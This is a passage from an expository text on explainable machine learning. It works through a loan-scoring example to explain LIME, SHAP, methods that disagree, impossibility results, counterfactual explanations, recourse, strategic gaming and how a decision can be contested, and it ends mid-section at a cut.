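A better procedure could not improve the worst case much, because Gupta and colleagues also constructed cases in which every explainable clustering has a total distance at least about ln k times the optimum when k is large, which nearly matches the upper bound. The upper bound grows slowly with k, reaching about 6.2 for 100 groups. For the related k-means problem, which uses squared distances, the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to k.

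These are worst cases, and ordinary data often allows good explainable clusterings. The loss is also in how tight the groups are, not in predictive accuracy, so the theorem doesn't show how much accuracy the bank would lose by using an interpretable loan model. But it does show that making a model readable sometimes means losing some quality, however hard the developer tries.

### Images and text

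The case for interpretable models is weakest where single features, such as the pixels in a photograph, mean nothing on their own. A sparse tree that classified photographs by five pixels would be useless and hard to understand. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage on raw data such as images, sound and text. Baesens and colleagues call deep learning the uncontested state of the art in language and computer vision, though they are cautious about using it on ordinary tables of loan data.

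Rudin and colleagues respond by changing what counts as interpretable. For images they favour networks that reason from cases, comparing parts of a new picture with parts of pictures from the training data. Such a network might classify a bird by how closely its head and wing resemble those of known examples. They report that several such designs lose no accuracy even on difficult benchmarks. A person can see which comparisons led to the output and judge whether they are sensible. But a deep network still computes the resemblance, and people can't follow that step, so the model is only partly interpretable by Rudin and colleagues' own distinction. Researchers are also trying to build interpretable language models, where the gap between what people can read and what performs best is at least as wide.

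Errors like the asthma rule also occur in image models. Rudin describes a neural network for X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some of the images and indicated the type of machine. Its accuracy could have collapsed at a hospital with different equipment. Rudin would prefer an interpretable model here, but she grants that a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem too. Where no interpretable model performs well enough, developers have to rely on post-hoc explanations to find such errors.

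## Scoring the influence of each input: LIME and SHAP

A post-hoc method leaves the model and its accuracy unchanged, so any error it introduces is in the explanation. Such an error is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because the patient's later health often shows whether the diagnosis was correct but not whether the explanation was.

The best-known post-hoc methods, most prominently LIME and SHAP, score each feature's influence on a single output. These scores are called feature attributions.

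### LIME

Even a complicated curve looks like a straight line if one zooms in far enough. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, applies this idea to a model. It ignores most of what the model does and approximates it only near one case:

1. Make many altered copies of the case. For a text this means deleting random words, for a picture greying out random patches, and for a table adding noise to the numbers or swapping in other values.
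2. Feed each copy to the model and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the weighted copies, usually a weighted sum of a few features. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the black box, x is the original case, z is an altered copy and D is the distance between x and z. Ω is a penalty for complexity, for instance a ban on using more than ten features. σ sets how quickly the weights shrink as D grows, and so how large a neighbourhood the explanation describes. In 2016, LIME could explain one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies.

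The loan model has so few features that we can list every copy instead of drawing copies at random. Each copy takes some values from our applicant and the rest from the reference applicant. Suppose each changed value divides a copy's weight by three.

| Values taken from our applicant | Score | Weight in LIME |
|---|---|---|
| none | 46 | 1/27 |
| income | 52 | 1/9 |
| debt | 42 | 1/9 |
| missed payment | 42 | 1/9 |
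| income and debt | 48 | 1/3 |
| income and missed payment | 48 | 1/3 |
| debt and missed payment | 34 | 1/3 |
| all three | 40 | 1 |

The best-fitting sum starts at 48.25, adds 6 for our applicant's income, and subtracts 7 for the debt and 7 for the missed payment. The total is 40.25, slightly more than the true score of 40, because no plain sum can reproduce the interaction between debt and missed payments. The result also depends on σ, which LIME provides no principled way to choose. With a very small neighbourhood both 7s approach 8, and if all copies count equally they become 6.

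### Shapley values and SHAP

Game theorists had already studied how to divide the winnings of a team fairly among members who contribute more together than they would separately. The Shapley value is their best-known solution. To apply it to the loan, start with the reference applicant and swap in our applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. Then repeat this for every possible order and take each feature's average. As a formula, the value for feature i is

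φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have our applicant's values. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Income adds 6 points in every order. Debt lowers the score by 4 points if it comes before the missed payment (46 to 42, or 52 to 48) and by 8 points if it comes after (42 to 34, or 48 to 40). Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so debt's average effect is −6. The same reasoning gives −6 for the missed payment. The three values, +6, −6 and −6, sum to −6, the difference between our applicant's 40 and the reference applicant's 46.

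Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce an explanation of the same form, a baseline plus one number per feature. They then proved that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values have three properties together:

- Local accuracy: the baseline and the numbers add up to the model's output.
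- Missingness: an absent feature gets zero. In the loan example "absent" means "set to the reference value", so a feature on which the two applicants agree gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination, the feature's number does not fall.

LIME's scores above violated local accuracy by a quarter of a point. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) points out that Saabas values, an older method for tree models, add up correctly but violate consistency because they do not average over all orders of the inputs. In the loan example, a single order would give 8 points to whichever of debt and missed payment came last, and only 4 to the other.

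Exact Shapley values require an output for every combination of features. The loan model has 8 combinations, but a model with 20 features has more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum to sampled combinations, as LIME does, but uses the three properties to determine how much weight each combination gets in the fit. In our table, the rows for "none" and "all three" get infinite weight, so the sum must match their outputs exactly. The other six rows get equal weights, and the fit gives +6, −6 and −6.

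### Why an attribution is not the effect of a change

The missed payment has a Shapley value of −6, but removing it would raise our applicant's score by 8, from 40 to 48. Both numbers are correct. They differ because four of the lost points come from having the extra debt and the missed payment together. The Shapley value assigns two of these points to each feature, while removing either feature restores all four. The effects of separate changes therefore don't add up to the actual difference of −6, since 6 − 8 − 8 is −10.

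How much this matters depends on how people use the numbers. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example from US consumer credit, where a lender must state its main reasons for refusing credit. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Overdue debts add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are then 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the overdue debts and the inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower this applicant's score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

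Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that lenders should rank features by the effect of changing each one alone. Suppose a penalty applies to anyone with at least one of two faults, and an applicant has both. Correcting either fault alone leaves the penalty in place, so that ranking would score both faults at zero. Any single number per feature leaves out part of an interaction's effect. A lender could report the interaction itself, as the additive models with pairwise terms do, but the explanation would be longer.

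### The choice of comparison

All these numbers also depend on the reference applicant. The bank approved three people in our earlier example, and using each one as the reference gives a different set of Shapley values for the same refusal.

| Compared with | Income | Debt | Missed payment | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant (score 46) | +6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Third applicant (score 53) | −9 | −4 | 0 | −13 |
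| Fifth applicant (score 55) | −4 | −4.5 | −6.5 | −15 |

Our applicant's income counts in favour of the loan in one comparison and against it in the others. The missed payment scores zero in the comparison with the third applicant, who also missed one. A bank could hide its penalty for missed payments by choosing that comparison, even though every number it published would be correct.

Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof applies only after somebody has decided what the model's output is when some features are absent, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference, so using zeros, means or medians can fundamentally change the attributions. For example, a black image may be a tolerable substitute for a missing picture, but an income of zero is a very unusual value, not a neutral one.

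For a refused loan, Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing the applicant with someone just above the pass mark, since the applicant wants to know why the bank did not approve the loan. Our reference applicant, with 46 points against a pass mark of 45, fits this well. The procedure they examined, proposed by a US bank, allows this choice, but its published illustration used a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile on every feature. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) averages over real applicants who passed. It sorts the features into six groups, so an exact answer takes only 64 model runs per reference. However, an applicant with a bad number for revolving credit cannot tell from it whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

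SHAP programs often average over a large background dataset instead of using one reference person. They need a rule for filling in the absent features. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) distinguishes three such rules: draw the values at random, draw them from cases that match the known features, or follow a causal model of how the features affect one another.

Random filling and matching on known features give different answers when features are correlated. Suppose half of the applicants with a debt of 4 have missed a payment, and the bank sends a reminder letter to exactly those people. The loan formula doesn't use the letter. An applicant in this group who missed a payment scores 2 points below the group's average. Matching on known features assigns −1 to the missed payment and −1 to the letter, because knowing about either is enough to predict the lower score. Random filling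 correctly assigns −2 and 0, but it has to run the model on applicants who got a letter without missing a payment. No such applicants exist, and a more complex model may give them odd scores. Causal filling could avoid both problems, but few banks have a reliable causal model of their customers.

Chance also affects the explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces differences between them to the choice of background data, sampling of feature combinations and retraining of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling among the sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Developers can reduce sampling error by drawing more samples.

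*RelShap* (2026), by contrast, describes the effect of the reference data as negligible, as long as it resembles the model's training data. This is compatible with the table above. Two large random samples of the same customers will have nearly the same average, so switching between them hardly changes the scores. The scores do change a great deal if the comparison is with only the successful customers instead of all customers.

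### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often explanation methods contradict each other in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods to models trained on four datasets. Gradient-based methods measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. One model was a neural network trained on seven features from the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked several defendants' features in roughly opposite orders.

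Agreement was worse on news articles, where the features are words. For most pairs, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both score patches of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 of them had run into disagreements between methods. In a separate online survey, 86% of the responses about how to resolve these disagreements were either arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or admissions of not knowing.

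Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the figures are correct answers to different questions. For our applicant, an extra thousand euros of debt costs 2 points, the Shapley value of the debt is −6, and cutting the debt to the reference applicant's level would add 8 points. Any of these figures becomes misleading when a program displays it as a bar labelled "importance".

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), an early attempt to reduce disagreement between explanation methods, adds their agreement to the training objective and lets the developer set its weight. This makes the explanations easier to use, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. It also changes the model, so predictive accuracy may change too.

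### Proofs of what attributions cannot show

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more serious limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks that adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the case.

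Suppose a user has only the attribution and wants to infer whether a small increase in some feature would raise or lower the output. Any rule for doing this has one probability of being right when the true answer is "raise" and another when it is "lower". By the theorem, if each probability is taken for the model on which the rule does worst in that case, the two add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

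The proof constructs pairs of models that behave differently near the case but have the same attribution. For example, two imaginary banks might score people on debt alone. At Bank A, every extra thousand euros of debt lowers the score by one point. At Bank B, the score drops by 6 points as debt goes from 4,000 to 6,000 euros, then rises by one point per extra thousand. An applicant who owes 8,000 euros scores 4 points lower than a reference applicant who owes 4,000 at both Bank A (−4) and Bank B (−6 + 2 = −4), so debt has an attribution of −4 at both. Yet paying off a thousand euros would raise the applicant's score at Bank A and lower it at Bank B. The attribution measures the total change in score between the reference and the applicant, so it cannot show how a small change in the applicant's debt would affect the score.

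To test attributions on models more realistic than Bank B's absurd rule, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the model's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that rely only on the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

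The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It covers worst cases, for models about as flexible as neural networks and small changes to the case being explained. SHAP still correctly divides up the gap between two applicants. But people who read "debt: −4" will usually assume that less debt would help, and the theorem shows that they cannot count on that.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question and then querying the model directly. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and a developer wants to know whether changing a feature by 5% can ever move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, n random queries detect such an effect with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which is 92% for five queries. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels where a watermark might appear, the method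 needs about 20,000 queries to reach a 90% probability of detection. That would be slow for a person, but a program with access to the model can run them easily.

Later work has found the same weakness in language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of altering those features. The SHAP values correlated modestly with the size of the effects (0.26 to 0.28) but not reliably with their direction, whereas the weights of a linear model correlated with direction at 0.41.

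*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a separate limit, which applies to features that closely track each other. No ranking of such features can be faithful to the model, stable and complete (putting every feature in order) all at once. The argument starts from the Rashomon effect, in which equally accurate models rely on different features. If income and rent carry nearly the same information, one model may depend mostly on income and another mostly on rent. If retraining moves the bank from one model to the other, a faithful ranking has to change, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them. The paper's fix, called DASH, uses an ensemble of models. Averaging across them would put income and rent roughly level, which is stable and probably describes the data better, but describes the particular model that refused the loan less accurately.

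### Measuring fidelity without a known truth

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that were already readable, so that they could compare its explanations with how the models actually worked. They trained decision trees and weighted sums that used at most ten words to classify a product review, then counted how many of those words LIME found. On average, it found more than 90%. This is a sensible check, but it doesn't show how well LIME performs on complex models, which are the ones that need a post-hoc explanation.

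Nobody knows the true attribution for a complex model, so researchers usually test explanations by removing or altering features and observing the output. The result can depend on the details of the test. In the credit example with the joint effect of 4, suppose one explanation names only credit use and another names only overdue debts. Removing credit use lowers the risk score by 4, and removing overdue debts lowers it by 3, so credit use is the better explanation on this test. But keeping only credit use leaves 0 of the original 9.5 points, while keeping only overdue debts leaves 3, so overdue debts is better on this second test. Shanklin and colleagues show that three established measures, two of which work roughly like these, can reverse each other's rankings. They argue that evaluators must justify their choice of measure by what the explanation is for.

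Removal tests can also be circular. *FairFRESH* (2026), a paper on a system that recommends food to households, reports a correlation of 0.763 between the Shapley values of the system's components and the loss from removing each one. The paper cautions that the test removes components the same way the Shapley calculation does, so it mainly shows that the calculation is consistent with itself. A correlation can also hide errors in the size of the values. In the loan example, the Shapley values +6, −6 and −6 correlate perfectly with the effects of restoring each reference value, even though two of those effects are 8 points, not 6.

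Another weakness of removal tests, shared by LIME and SHAP, is that they query the model about artificial cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this by building models that decided real cases purely by race or sex but used harmless features on the artificial ones. On data about defendants, crime rates and loans, the explanations mostly ranked a harmless feature as most important. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP, but a regulator who relied on either could have approved a discriminatory model.

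In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tested a fix called AXE, a measure that uses only real cases. AXE finds the people in the data who are most similar to the person in question, comparing only the features that the explanation ranks highest. If the explanation has picked the right features, the model's outputs for these people should predict its output for that person, and AXE checks whether they do.

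Rawal and colleagues recreated the disguised models in ten variants, and AXE scored the true explanation above the false ones in every variant. Two older measures, which alter features and track changes in the output, failed in three and seven variants respectively because the disguise also distorted their scores. In one test on loan data, AXE gave 1.00 to the explanation that identified the applicant's sex as the influential input and 0.68 to the one that identified the decoy.

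These tests favoured AXE because each model depended on one feature and the decoys carried little information about it. AXE would do worse with the reminder letters, which predict the loan model's output as well as the missed payments do. An explanation that attributed the output to the letters would score the same as the correct one. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that, despite several detection strategies, nobody can completely rule out explanations that make a biased model look fair.

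### Finding faults in a model

Defenders of attributions reply that a developer looking for faults needs only a clue to follow up, not a complete or perfectly accurate explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that it was using words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained with many such words removed reached 69.0% on the web pages, although it scored lower on the held-out messages, at 88.6%.

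In another of their tests, a deliberately bad classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After they saw LIME's explanations, 25 did. (Whether explanations help people in ordinary use is a harder matter, with much more mixed results.)

Attributions can also help reveal that a model has learned nothing useful. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* describes a model trained to predict a random number from 20 other random numbers. SHAP showed that the model relied on many of them. Permutation importance, which measures how much the error grows when one feature is shuffled in the test data, showed that none of them improved its predictions. From both results, a developer can conclude that the model has memorised noise.

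This defence is convincing up to a point, and it fits the evidence on disguised models. A suspicious attribution is useful even if it is sometimes a false alarm, because the developer can check it by changing the feature and querying the model. A reassuring attribution is much weaker evidence, especially when it comes from a company that wants its model approved. Unlike the developer, our applicant has no access to the model and can't check any of the three numbers in the letter.

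## Counterfactual explanations, recourse and contesting a decision

The bank could write to our applicant, "If your debt had been 5.5, we would have approved the loan," instead of sending three attributions. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change would have led to a different outcome. The applicant can test this claim about the model by reducing the debt to 5.5 and applying again. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give such statements to anyone who asks, since they can do so without publishing the model. The statements were meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, though one counterfactual rarely does all three.

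### Searching for the nearest approved case

Several different facts would have got our applicant the 45 points needed for approval:

| What would have been different | Score | Could the applicant bring it about? |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 41 instead of 36 | 45 | Perhaps, with a better-paid job |
| Debt of 5.5 instead of 8 | 45 | Yes, by paying off 2.5 |
| Income of 38 and debt of 6.5 | 45 | Yes, with a smaller raise and some saving |
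| No missed payment | 48 | No, unless the record is wrong |

Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that works. Their search leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts one person's data until the output reaches a target, by minimising

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is the altered data, f(x′) is the model's output for it, y′ is the target and d is a distance. The number λ sets how much missing the target matters compared with staying close to the real data. Suppose the search can change only our applicant's income, and the distance is the change in income divided by 6. With λ = 0.05 the search stops at an income of 39.3 and a score of 43.3. With λ = 1 it reaches an income of 40.9 and a score of 44.9. A program therefore repeats the search, increasing λ each time, until the score is close enough to 45. It also starts from several random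 points, because a single search can get stuck on a complicated model. The different answers give the person several counterfactuals to choose from.

The 6 comes from the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is how far a typical person's value lies from the median. For the five applicants in our earlier table, it is 6 for income and 1 for debt. Raising the income by 5 is then a distance of 0.83, while cutting the debt by 2.5 is a distance of 2.5, so the search picks the income. Without the division, the debt would be the smaller change. With squared differences and no division, the answer would be an income of 37 and a debt of 6, because squaring favours several small changes over one large one. (For missed payments the MAD is zero, since most of the five have none, and the formula breaks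 down. A developer has to invent some other scale, and that choice decides whether the missed payment ever comes out as the nearest change.)

The nearest case can also be impossible. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With a plain squared distance, the search returned fractional and negative values for race. After they restricted race to its two recorded values, it returned a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Dividing by the MAD solved that problem and made the counterfactuals readable. For example, one student with an exam score of 28 would have got an average prediction if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white.

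This is useful evidence that the network's prediction for that student depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the prediction was independent of race, because it describes only one way to change the output, and race may still matter in another.

The difficulty is worse for images, where a search for the smallest change usually finds an alteration of the pixels that people can barely see but that completely changes the classification. Researchers already knew such alterations as a way to attack image classifiers. They satisfy the formula but explain nothing, so Wachter and colleagues also require x′ to come from a world that is possible as well as close.

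### Changes within a person's power

A plausible counterfactual may still be useless as advice. A 30-year-old cannot act on "if you had been 45". Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned this into a condition on the search. They look for the action a that minimises

cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

where A(x) is the set of changes open to that person. Age isn't in it. A doctorate is in it in only one direction, since people can gain one but not lose it. Cost can reflect how far the person would have to move up or down the population's ranking on each feature, which is a rough stand-in for effort.

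The method requires a linear model, but the bank's formula isn't linear because it multiplies debt by missed payments. The bank believes our applicant missed a payment, which they cannot undo. With the number of missed payments held constant, the formula becomes 50 + (income − 30) − 2 × debt, which is linear. If the applicant can't raise their income above 38 or reduce their debt below 7, their best possible score is 50 + 8 − 14 = 44, and no action leads to a loan. The program can prove this, typically in under a tenth of a second, whereas a search that finds no counterfactual might have missed one.

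Ustun and colleagues also use the program to check a model on a whole population before anyone deploys it. A linear model that uses only features people can change, and that doesn't refuse everyone, gives everybody some route to approval, though for some it may mean raising their income from $50,000 to $1 million. Adding a feature such as age can remove the route for some people, but it can also make the model more accurate and harder to manipulate, so the developer does have to trade accuracy against recourse here. Making the model readable doesn't remove this trade-off, because our applicant could have the bank's whole formula and still have no way to reach 45.

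Both searches treat features as if people could change each one without affecting the others. Suppose our applicant borrows 2 for a training course and gets a job that pays 41. According to the letter, that income would be enough for approval, but the debt is now 10, and the score is 50 + 11 − 20 = 41. Wachter and colleagues concede that such side effects can undermine their counterfactuals as advice. They left out causal relationships on purpose because accurate causal models are hard to build and aren't needed to find a clerical error. A typing mistake in the debt field, for example, has no effect on income.

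### Who decides what the applicant hears

All four changes in the table would have led to approval, and in practice the bank chooses which ones go in the letter. If the record of the missed payment is wrong, only the last row would alert the applicant. If the search used the recommended distance and covered only income and debt, the letter would mention an income of 41. The applicant would then look for a better job and never learn about the false entry.

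The facts that help a person contest a decision tend to be ones they cannot easily change, such as race, sex or a past event, and advice on recourse leaves those facts out. A bank that sends only actionable advice will therefore tend to withhold the grounds for a complaint, even if it acts in good faith and follows the best technical literature. Huang and Grote point out that a decision maker can also select counterfactuals to suit itself, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking.

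Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several diverse counterfactuals, and the EU's highest court has since suggested that people could be told how different data would have changed their result. Several counterfactuals are better than one, but with twenty features there are far too many combinations to list in a letter, and the bank still decides which to include.

Huang and Grote argue that applicants should be free to rely on any counterfactual that is true of the model, even if it is not the nearest. In their example, a company would have hired a man called Kenji if he had had one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. The extra year may be the smaller change by the company's measure, but Kenji should still be able to use the counterfactual about race, because the company has no right to take race into account and any measure of "smaller" is debatable. This seems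 right, since otherwise a company could defeat a discrimination complaint by changing its measure.

### Why good advice can stop working

Suppose our applicant follows the advice, gets the debt down to 5.5 and applies again a year later. By then the bank may have retrained its model because the economy changed or because it fixed errors in its data. Even retraining on the same data can give a slightly different model, and the applicants most likely to be rejected as a result are those who did just enough to pass under the old one.

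Wachter and colleagues suggest that the bank could keep the old model for people who have received advice based on it, or promise in a contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. The promise protects the applicant well but puts the risk on the bank, which will lose money if the advice improves people's scores without making them more likely to repay.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines gaming as a response that changes the prediction but not the real outcome, and improvement as one that changes the outcome for the better. Opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score is gaming, while paying off debt from earnings is probably improvement.

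*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that advice can stop working when it encourages people to game the model. In its example, a company screens applicants for software jobs with a model that has learned that good programmers often have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company could advise a rejected applicant to get the degree or to be more active on GitHub. The degree would teach the applicant something, but GitHub activity is mostly a result of being a good programmer, and free tools can fake it. Once enough applicants use these tools, the activity no longer predicts skill, the retrained model no longer uses it, and applicants who followed that advice are rejected again.

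The same thing can happen with loans. Suppose the bank lends only to groups in which at least 85% repay. Ninety of the 100 people with a recorded debt of 5.5 repay. Another 100 people owe 8, and 70 of them would repay. The bank advises this second group to get down to 5.5, and they do it by moving 2.5 into a relative's name. Now 200 people have a recorded debt of 5.5, and 160 of them, or 80%, repay. The retrained model therefore refuses them all, including those who never owed more than 5.5. If the second group had paid off the 2.5 and become as reliable as the first, the rate would have stayed at 90%.

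König and colleagues prove that advice survives retraining if, once the bank has a person's new data, also knowing that the person acted on advice would not help it predict the outcome. The relatives trick fails this condition because people who took the advice repay 70% of the time, while others with the same record repay 90%.

They then compare three ways of choosing advice, each of which looks for the cheapest option that meets a condition:

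- Counterfactual explanation: the model approves the altered data.
- Causal recourse: the model will probably approve the person after they act, taking into account how the action affects their other features.
- Improvement-focused recourse: the person will probably repay after they act.

In their experiments, the first two often recommended changes that stopped working after retraining, while improvement-focused advice remained valid in a wide range of settings. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) had introduced that method in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, warning that other methods may "recommend fooling the predictor". The method's guarantees depend on correct causal knowledge, which banks rarely have. Following its advice may also take more effort, since earning a master's degree takes much longer than faking activity.

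The model can also be changed so that people gain less by gaming it. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, assume that people weigh the gain in score against the effort. If the features don't affect one another and effort grows with the square of the change, a person changes a feature by κ × w / (2c), where w is the feature's weight in the model, c is how hard it is to change and κ is how strongly people respond overall. People therefore most often manipulate features that are heavily weighted and easy to change, such as the number of card accounts. The researchers' procedure trains a model, predicts how people would respond and how that would affect their real outcomes, retrains on the result, and repeats until the model stops changing. They prove that this happens if people don't respond too strongly. On credit data, the resulting models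 gave people less reason to manipulate features that have no effect on repayment.

A company that uses such a model may lose some accuracy by giving less weight to GitHub activity, which is a good predictor as long as nobody fakes it. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) cites a result that rewarding real improvement conflicts with predictive accuracy unless the developer can measure every cause of the outcome. It proposes restricting advice to actions that improve both the prediction and the outcome, while letting auditors examine any counterfactual. That would stop the bank from recommending ways to game the model, but applicants could still discover them on their own.

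### What makes a decision wrong

All this advice assumes that the refusal was correct. An applicant who contests it believes that it was wrong, and in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König try to define "wrong". They judge a decision by the decision maker's own principles. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so ideally it would approve exactly those people. They call a decision that matches this ideal normatively correct.

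The bank can't see the future, so it settles for a rule: approve if the probability of repayment, given the applicant's features, is above a threshold τ. A decision that follows this rule with the true probability and the true features is epistemically correct, meaning that it is what the evidence warrants. The decision the bank really makes uses an estimated probability and the features on file:

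- ideal decision: approve if the person will repay
- warranted decision: approve if p(x) > τ
- actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here p is the true probability, p̂ is the model's estimate of it, x is the set of true features, and x̃ is the set of recorded ones. An actual decision can therefore go wrong because the model's estimate is inaccurate, the recorded features are wrong, or the features leave out something important. With a threshold of 85%, the bank also knowingly refuses many people who would have repaid. Those refusals can be warranted even though each is a mistake by the ideal standard.

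From these definitions come four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for overturning a decision at the top.

| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The decision does not fit the person's real outcome | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemically contestable | The decision is not what the person's true features warrant | Incorrect feature values, predictive multiplicity |
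| Somewhere contestable | The model decides some similar case wrongly | Counterfactuals or Anchors, with a sound rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is off for some similar case | LIME, with a sound rule of thumb |

Tying the standard to the bank's own principles is practical because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank finds it hard to reject an argument based on its own rules. But these definitions do not help an applicant who thinks the rules themselves are unfair. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this and leave such complaints to the literature on fairness.

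### An error somewhere nearby

Explanations can expose errors when they conflict with what people know about the world. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from a public dataset of German loans. A decision tree refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344, but the nearest counterfactual showed that it would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also indicated that a larger request improved the applicant's chances. This seems a strong reason to contest the decision.

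If a counterfactual shows that the model would have approved a larger loan than the one it refused, the model has made a mistake, but the counterfactual doesn't show which decision is wrong. The refusal may have been right, and approving the larger loan wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial model. Suppose a bank lends when the chance of repayment is above 50%, and its model doubles the true chance for everyone below 50%. A person with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is refused. A very similar person with a true chance of 26% gets an estimate of 52% and a loan. The first person can rightly object that the bank treats nearly identical people differently, but the bank should have refused both.

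LIME has the same limitation. When the true chance is above 50%, this model's estimate falls as that chance rises. For example, a person with a true chance of 60% gets an estimate of 80%, and someone with a true chance of 70% gets an estimate of 60%. LIME would show the wrong direction for both, yet approving them is correct. Anchors is a method that finds conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same output. It can also show that a model overrides a good reason for lending to some people, but not that it was wrong about the person who complains.

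The rule of thumb may also be mistaken. People expect similar applicants to get similar decisions, but a bank may lend to an 18-year-old and refuse a 17-year-old for legal reasons. A higher income may not always help an applicant as people expect, because very high incomes sometimes come from irregular self-employment.

The German example is also somewhat favorable to the complainant. The tree was deliberately overgrown and classified only 68% of test cases correctly. Approving everyone would have been more accurate, since 70% of borrowers in the data were good risks. Better models presumably make fewer such errors, though nearly all models make some.

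The argument about what it takes to overturn a decision is convincing. A 38-unit oddity could reasonably raise enough doubt to trigger a review, which is Huang and Grote's lower standard. But most models make errors on some inputs close to most people's, so a bank that reviewed every such case would review a large share of its refusals.

### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

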